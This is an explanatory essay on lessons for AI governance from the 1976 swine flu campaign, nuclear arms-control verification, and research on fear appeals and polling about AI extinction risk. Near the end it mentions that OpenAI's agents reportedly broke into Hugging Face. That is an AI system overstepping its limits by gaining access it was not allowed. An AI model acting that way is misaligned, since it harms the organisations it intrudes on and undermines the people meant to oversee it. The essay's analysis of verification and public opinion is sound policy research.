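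The numbers don't account for lost trust, which was Neustadt and Fineberg's main worry. They thought the CDC had lost much of its reputation and that people would accuse it of "crying 'wolf'" the next time it proposed something new. By 1978 members of Congress were already scoffing at a proposal from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* also describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccination. If lost trust kept the vaccine from saving even 1% of the 273,000 people in the example above, about 2,700 more would die in the next such pandemic, over a hundred times as many as the side effects killed. But the damage had limits, since Califano himself endorsed a smaller influenza programme within two years.

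Officials could also be criticized for doing too little. Richard Krause, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, supported the 1976 campaign and was told afterwards that he had overreacted. A few years later, critics accused him of dithering over AIDS.

The stakes are higher with AI, whether the alarm is false or real. A long slowdown in response to a false alarm could cost far more than $137 million, partly by delaying useful medicines, and ignoring a real warning could end in human extinction. The reasoning that supported vaccination in 1976 therefore doesn't automatically support every proposal to slow AI down. It best supports cheap preparations that would be useful even if the worst never happened, much like making the vaccine and storing it.

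Governments have not given pandemics the lasting priority that the 2023 statement assumes they deserve. In May 2026, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* concluded that the world was no safer than a decade earlier. Vaccines against mpox, a viral disease, took almost two years to reach poor countries in a recent outbreak, longer than COVID-19 vaccines had taken. Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now than before COVID* reported that the United States had left the WHO and that countries were still arguing over how to share information about new pathogens under a planned treaty. The Board's mandate also ends this year.

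## Whether nuclear arms control can serve as a model for AI

If countries agreed to slow AI down, each would want to verify that the others had done so. Epidemics offer little guidance on verification, but American and Soviet officials worked on it for four decades, and some of their methods would suit AI. Inspectors could count chips and watch large data centres, much as they counted missiles and watched silos. Finding out what a company had trained on those chips would be far harder, and nuclear history offers no way to get back a model that someone has copied.

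*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that people writing about AI often confuse the two main kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In the other, rival states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised never to own nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which of their sites it may visit. An AI agreement would have to begin with the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, so the treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent than the IAEA.

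### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material. They have four parts:

1. **Declaration.** The government lists its nuclear material and the places that hold it.
2. **Counting.** Each plant keeps accounts. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure.
3. **Sealing.** Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.
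4. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice, and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared work.

If a country diverts 8 kilograms of ready-to-use plutonium, which the agency considers enough for a bomb, the agency aims to detect it within about a month. At a large plant, inspectors can't do this by measurement alone. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also needs seals, cameras and visits.

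It helps inspectors that uranium and plutonium are radioactive and that making them usable in a bomb takes large, specialised plants. Even so, safeguards work much better on declared material than on secret programmes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, considers safeguards with this protocol the strongest widely used system against the spread of nuclear weapons.

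### From chips to model weights

People who want to control AI through its hardware would count chips instead of uranium. Chips are easier to count because they are separate items with serial numbers, while some uranium gets stuck in pipes and has to be estimated. A handful of companies also make nearly all the advanced chips. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, as Sastry and colleagues note in a study that Hatz reviews. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters search of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services.

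Data centres are the best match for missile silos, because a big training run needs a big building. Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run at the threshold in Biden's executive order would then need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

With cooling, 30,000 AI chips might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site that large, but a developer could split the work among ten smaller ones. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed. If training became three times as efficient every year, the same model would need only about 1,100 chips after three years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen far less. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms, and the US government has said that 4 would be enough.

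Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips computed. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that anyone with the model's weights can check but nobody can turn back into weights. The developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would sample chips at random, compare the fingerprints with the record, and repeat small pieces of the training to verify it. If 5% of a country's registered chips had worked on a hidden run, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Like the safeguards in Iraq, this scheme could miss a secret stockpile, because inspectors would sample only registered chips.

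The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights. If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the plant's accounts will show a shortfall, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so no inventory check will reveal the theft. The thief can also turn one copy into thousands.

Inspectors cannot measure whether an AI model is dangerous. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. According to the paper, AI has no comparable test because methods for studying the inside of a model don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

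### The 1963 argument over inspections

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect tests in the atmosphere from far away, but underground tests were harder to identify because some looked like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The West therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow said the inspectors would be "NATO spies", according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

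| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow would allow |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawing the offer |

Part of the trouble was a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections might be enough. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) explained that Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev made his new offer expecting the Americans to accept it, but they expected him to raise it.

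Moscow also wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, while the West wanted to settle the procedures first. In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), suggests that neither side would move because it might make a concession and still not get a treaty. The reported offer of 30 inspections over seven years, in *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, was an attempt to break this deadlock.

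Science couldn't settle how many inspections a year were enough. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that seismographs left 100 suspicious tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. Seven inspections chosen at random would have a 7% chance of reaching the test site, and three would have a 3% chance. If better instruments cut the list to ten, the chances would rise to 70% and 30%, so three inspections with good instruments would be more likely to reach the site than seven with poor ones. But no instrument can show how high the chance of catching a cheat needs to be. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) concludes that three and seven were each a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

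In July 1963, negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and finished the treaty within ten days, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty needed no inspectors on any country's territory, and the arms race continued through underground testing.

An AI agreement could easily end the same way. Governments might limit very large training runs, which they can detect from buildings and power lines, but leave out what is harder to check, such as better algorithms, smaller runs, and the extra computing a finished model uses to reason through a hard problem. Developers would then put more effort into those. The 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout that had frightened people, but a limit on large training runs might not remove the danger people fear from AI.

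### What inspectors would learn besides the answer

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but each could go on training whatever it liked. The agreement would give warning rather than set limits. He sees three difficulties even with this:

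- **Evidence comes with secrets.** To check the size of a run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. That also reveals how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and how its best laboratory works. Missile silos were easy to check because they had one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and AI data centres are somewhere in between.
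- **Better monitoring is also better spying.** A rival could combine brief reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a new model was due. It could also store the reports and study them later with better AI.
- **Politics decides what is good enough.** A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. Opponents of a full test ban stressed that this was possible, and supporters stressed how difficult it was. Both were right.

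Each difficulty makes the others worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks mean more spying. Daley thinks a better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

His main remedy is to design checks that reveal whether a country kept the rule and as little else as possible. Under New START, for example, the host country could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. For AI, Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result without showing the data. Daley cites recent work that reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but he regards it as unproven against a hostile state. Intelligence agencies would also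 keep collecting whatever they could by other means.

### An agency for AI

Hassabis has cited the IAEA as an example for AI, and Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an agency on the same scale, according to AI Frontiers. Hatz found that most studies of the idea stress its limits. The IAEA can report violations but can't punish them. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Many of the studies also express doubt that inspectors could keep up with software that changes every few months.

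Private companies are a further problem, since the IAEA deals mainly with governments. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that frontier AI companies can change global security faster than states can write rules. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes an agency modeled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, because that body already works with private industry. The agency would also have a remote monitoring network like the one used for the nuclear test ban, drawing on data about electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong.

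Unusual patterns of computing would automatically trigger some of those visits. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand an inspection of another, but none ever has, and AMC Insights argues that members don't make such demands when the suspect has a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no country would have to make the accusation, but nobody could force the United States or China to admit the inspectors.

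LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international bodies. International inspection also depends on domestic oversight. IAEA inspectors check the accounts of nuclear material that national authorities keep, and an AI inspectorate would similarly need each government to know what chips its companies had.

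### Keeping chips from rivals

Dodge and Hochberg think any AI treaty would be a mistake. They expect that China would cheat while American courts would make American companies comply. They also say computing time, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing that claim. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services from China and other adversaries. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these will last another five to ten years.

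Their examples of smuggling and cloud access also count against their own policy. If officials can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will struggle to keep the chips out of China. They could fairly reply that export controls only have to slow a rival down, whereas a treaty may fail if one large violation goes unnoticed.

Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, countries that regulate their own frontier AI would share its benefits and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg point out that technology and trained people from that era sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. The same could happen with AI, since a chip that a hospital uses can also train a model.

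### Deterrence by sabotage

In Hendrycks's "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states need no treaty because fear of sabotage keeps them from racing to superintelligence. Rivals might begin with cyberattacks and later bomb data centres.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, but under Hendrycks's scheme a state would have to strike first, based on its estimate of how far a rival's research had got. This is an important weakness in the comparison. The state could start a war between nuclear powers over nothing if it overestimated the rival's progress, while an underestimate might mean that the rival had already copied the model to safety. The threat also depends on good information about the rival's laboratories, so it doesn't avoid the problem of verification.

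Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest that states could instead threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, which might let rival AI powers coexist. This would be hard to combine with the previous idea, which requires data centres to be targets.

Recent attempts at sabotage aren't encouraging. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it bargain away its programme have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Sabotaging American or Chinese AI development would probably be harder, because both countries are far stronger than Iran and a file is much easier to copy than an enrichment plant.

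### Whether there is enough time

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that earlier verification systems "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and added, "We don't have that long." According to the Council on Foreign Relations article that quotes this, Anthropic also believes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

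Nuclear history partly supports Anthropic. From 1976, an international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting explosions, which governments then used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. But the final negotiations for the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 took only ten days, because years of talks had already shown what each side would accept. Most of the time went into preparation, which people can begin before governments are ready to agree.

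That is why Panda and McKeon want researchers to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists measured the force of each other's nuclear tests. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that a dispute over such measurements had delayed ratification of a 1974 treaty, which took effect in 1990. Daley would like AI laboratories, chipmakers and governments to run similar trials in short cycles, to find out what each method detects and what information it leaks. Baker argued in 2023 that checks on AI might become no harder than those nuclear inspectors already manage, if researchers concentrate on chips and start early.

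People disagree about how much such work can achieve. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* credits technology with most of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, since rivals couldn't trust each other's promises until they could check them. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles were political. The history of the 1996 treaty supports their view. The treaty has a network of about 300 monitoring stations, but it has never come into force because the United States, China and several other countries haven't ratified it. Still, good verification can affect how much an agreement covers, even though it doesn't produce the agreement. When politicians did want a treaty in 1963, they agreed only to what their instruments could already check.

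### Agreements that freeze a lead

Nuclear history could be useful even if an AI agency modelled on the IAEA never works. Most objections to imitating the agency are about the technology, such as how easily people can copy software. The arguments of 1946 and 1963 were mainly about rivals who didn't trust each other, so their lessons don't depend on the technology. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec takes a sensible middle course by assessing 24 of the agency's tools one at a time.

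The Baruch Plan suggests that a proposal is hard to agree on if it leaves one side permanently ahead. An immediate worldwide pause would leave American companies in front, and China would have good reason to see it much as the Soviets saw Baruch's offer. Dodge and Hochberg suspect instead that China favours controls because it is behind and would use the time to catch up, so both governments can regard the same pause as a trick.

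But countries have sometimes accepted an unequal bargain. Most of the countries that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little hope of matching the superpowers. Many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and all were promised help with nuclear energy. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

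Unlike most of those countries, China has a realistic chance of catching up. It would probably want something in return for stopping, such as access to better chips or limits that are stricter for the leader. Daley's exchange of warnings would require less, since neither country would have to stop. But he admits it would appeal to the leader only if the leader doubted its advantage would last. A government that expected a few months' lead in AI to bring permanent dominance would have a strong reason to hide its next training run.

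## What extinction warnings do to the people who hear them

Any agreement to slow AI down would require governments to give something up, and elected leaders are more likely to do that if voters want it. Extinction warnings seem to make people think a catastrophe is more likely, at least right after they hear one. But few American voters consider AI one of the most important issues, and most already wanted more regulation before the warnings of September 2026.

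A warning may get people's attention without changing their beliefs, or change their beliefs without affecting which policies they support. People who support a policy may still never sign a petition or change their vote over it.

### When fear persuades

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. The best-known theory of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning make two judgements:

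1. They decide whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If not, they ignore the message.
2. If they do feel threatened, they decide whether anything would help and whether they could do it. People who see a remedy tend to act on the danger. People who don't see one try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

The 2023 extinction statement describes a danger but does not suggest anything ordinary readers can do about it, whereas an anti-smoking advertisement can describe lung cancer and then give a helpline number.

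*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. With an effect of that size, about 61% of people who had seen a message would agree with it more than the median person who hadn't.

| Kind of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Share above the comparison group's midpoint |
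|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 61% |
| With a statement that people can act or that acting will help | 0.43 | 67% |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 58% |
| Recommending a one-off action | 0.43 | 67% |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 58% |

As Witte's model predicts, messages that offered a remedy worked better, although this comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Messages without a remedy still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Across 21 samples, they also found that strong fear worked no better than moderate fear. If the same is true of AI, a speaker may gain little by saying that everyone could die rather than that very many people could.

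These results may not apply well to collective dangers, because 202 of the 248 samples tested health messages. A smoker can quit alone, but nobody can make frontier AI safe by changing their own habits. A 1965 experiment in the collection found a large effect on attitudes when the threat was to the listener's family (0.84) and almost none when it was to the nation (0.01). But each of those samples had fewer than 30 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

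Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking is. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people read messages about climate change written as if by someone living in the future. The letters increased readers' empathic concern, but did not make climate change seem less uncertain or make readers feel more personally connected to it. The researchers concluded that such messages have clear limits even when they stir emotion.

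### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

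Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that read none. Some read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some only about benefits. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

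The experiments did not consistently show that headlines about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In the first, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. The third and largest experiment did not find that drop, and people in all its groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

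This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. It is weaker evidence about years of news coverage, since participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. It also doesn't cover institutions, where extinction could still crowd out other subjects because newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

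### Which warnings people find convincing

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of the nuclear comparison. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the same warning about AI with a comparison to nuclear war, pandemics or electricity, or with no comparison. They could then see whether the comparison changed how likely people thought a disaster was, or whether it changed their preference between cooperation and a race. Until someone does this, the fear in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the nuclear comparison encourages all-or-nothing thinking is a reasonable guess.

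The experiments that come closest to testing the effect of comparisons to nuclear weapons change many things at once. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read Bill Joy's essay, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a neutral news article. These texts differ in length, style, date and argument, so even a large difference between the groups couldn't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

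Longer exposure to the argument can change beliefs a good deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them.

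But the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%. Nearly everyone had agreed before the talk, so it could do little to increase support for the 2023 statement's policy view. The audience had also chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the higher estimates lasted.

People find extinction less compelling than other reasons to worry about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which was the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction came in between, and those about existential risk did worst overall, though not in every age group.

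This method ranks messages against each other, so even the weakest one might persuade people who heard it alone. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message lowered the average for mental health. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, although that gives them a reason to find out which messages work.

Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their ranking. They argue that people push away reminders of death, citing terror management theory, which says that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions about fear appeals that other researchers had drawn from the theory, and found support for none of them. The simpler explanation is that people can picture losing a job and know someone who has lost one.

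A real incident may be more convincing than a famous person's warning. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which American liberals and conservatives used dials to react to a script as they heard it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

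The firm also changed other parts of the script and doesn't say how large the improvement was, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The result fits the success of the campaign against fallout, which also relied on harm that was already happening.

### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity in different ways. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave people a list of possible causes of extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov survey that asked about AI directly. In March 2026 YouGov asked about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. After the September warnings, Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the details of a Public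 First poll for Politico, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later.

| Date | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Which causes of human extinction are most likely? (Choose up to three) | 16% chose AI |
| October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
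| May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Late September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The 16% and the 53% come from YouGov surveys only two months apart. In August, people could choose only three dangers from a list of AI and ten others, while in October they could call AI dangerous without ranking it against anything. Asking about concern also tends to produce higher numbers than asking about likelihood, because someone can be concerned about a danger they think has a 5% chance of happening.

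A single poll can produce several headlines. In the Public First survey, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. Common Dreams added the first two groups for its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). An editor could have chosen 78% by counting everyone who saw any risk, or 17% by counting only those who were almost certain.

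People rank AI last among the three dangers in the 2023 statement. In August 2025, 55% of Americans named nuclear war among the likeliest causes of extinction and 26% named a pandemic. Before COVID-19, a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, asked Americans about 15 global risks. They rated harm from AI as somewhat less likely than harm from infectious disease or weapons of mass destruction, and as having a smaller impact, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

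When the research group Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a sample of Americans in June 2023, roughly six in ten agreed with it and about a quarter disagreed.

Three years of warnings seem to have affected liberals and conservatives differently. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. The warnings may have persuaded liberals, but liberals may also have turned against AI because President Trump embraced it, and repeated polls can't separate these causes.

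### From worry to votes

Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's survey listed AI among their two most important issues. Extinction seemed likely to 27% of voters, but Jain reports that exactly 25% of voters held that belief without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely (2 ÷ 27), barely more than the share among voters in general.

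This may mean that many people who say extinction is likely don't believe it in the way they believe everyday facts. Or they may think that voting won't help, as Witte's theory would predict, or that the danger is decades away. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Support for regulation is much broader than worry about extinction, and it existed before the September warnings. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards won every time (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In late September a Quinnipiac University poll found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The polls' questions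 differ too much to show whether the September warnings raised support.

Belief in the danger probably adds some support for regulation. In seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to favour it, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But favouring regulation could lead people to see AI as riskier, or a general distrust of new technology could lead to both views. In the focus groups, Engagious found support for six specific policies whether or not people worried about catastrophe. People may want AI companies to report incidents because they worry about fraud or privacy, for example.

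Americans are less united on how much to slow AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. But in the Public First survey, 48% agreed with a pause on more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue. That question offered no option to slow down, so some people who preferred that probably chose the pause.

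There is much less evidence about what people do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement, the open letter calling for a pause and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In the October 2025 survey in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone can use a chatbot and still sincerely fear AI, since giving up the chatbot would do almost nothing to reduce the danger.

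### The atomic scientists' campaign of fear

After Hiroshima, the atomic scientists deliberately tried to frighten the public. The chemist Harold Urey told readers of the magazine *Collier's* in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the aim as scaring people into being rational.

Their best-known publication was *One World or None*, a short book of essays that appeared in March 1946, cost a dollar and sold about 100,000 copies. Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard all contributed. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what the same kind of bomb would do to Manhattan, street by street. The book also proposed international control of atomic energy as a remedy.

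In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer argued that this campaign helped the cause it opposed. The scientists taught Americans to fear atomic attack, but international control soon looked hopeless. Politicians and generals could then offer a still-frightened public safety through a larger arsenal and a harder line against the Soviet Union. In Witte's theory, too, frightened people look for a remedy that seems to work. Building more bombs had the advantage of not requiring Soviet consent.

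Boyer drew on magazines, radio programmes, sermons, cartoons, letters and opinion polls. They show that the scientists meant to frighten people, that their imagery spread widely, and that supporters of armament came to use the same pictures of ruined American cities. In *One World or None*, one such supporter, General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the army's air forces, had already stressed the need to be able to strike back. Rabinowitch came to accept part of the criticism, writing in 1951 that scientists had frightened many people into "abject fear or blind hatred".

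It is much harder to show that the campaign caused support for armament. Most Americans already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb in September 1945, before the campaign had properly begun. The Soviet spy cases of 1946, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 then gave people other reasons to want more weapons. Americans might have supported a larger arsenal even without the campaign.

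Boyer's argument also depends on the campaign having frightened people deeply. When researchers from Cornell University surveyed Americans in the summer of 1946, most said the bomb didn't worry them much. To test the argument properly, researchers would have needed to follow the same people over several years and see whether those the scientists had frightened most later supported armament most strongly. Nobody collected such data, so Boyer's account is plausible but can't be confirmed.

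A later attempt to frighten Americans about nuclear war also had uncertain results. About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film in which Soviet missiles hit Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with changing opinion and policy, and think it worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But the political scientist William Adams and colleagues surveyed people before and after it aired and found very little change in their views on nuclear policy. The film may have had more effect on President Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

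Researchers could test Boyer's idea more easily on AI than on the bomb, by frightening one randomly chosen group, then asking everyone whether they preferred an international agreement or a race. The evidence so far is only suggestive. In the Public First survey, 43% of Americans would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take risks to keep the lead. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, the kind of fear Boyer thought led to armament. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.
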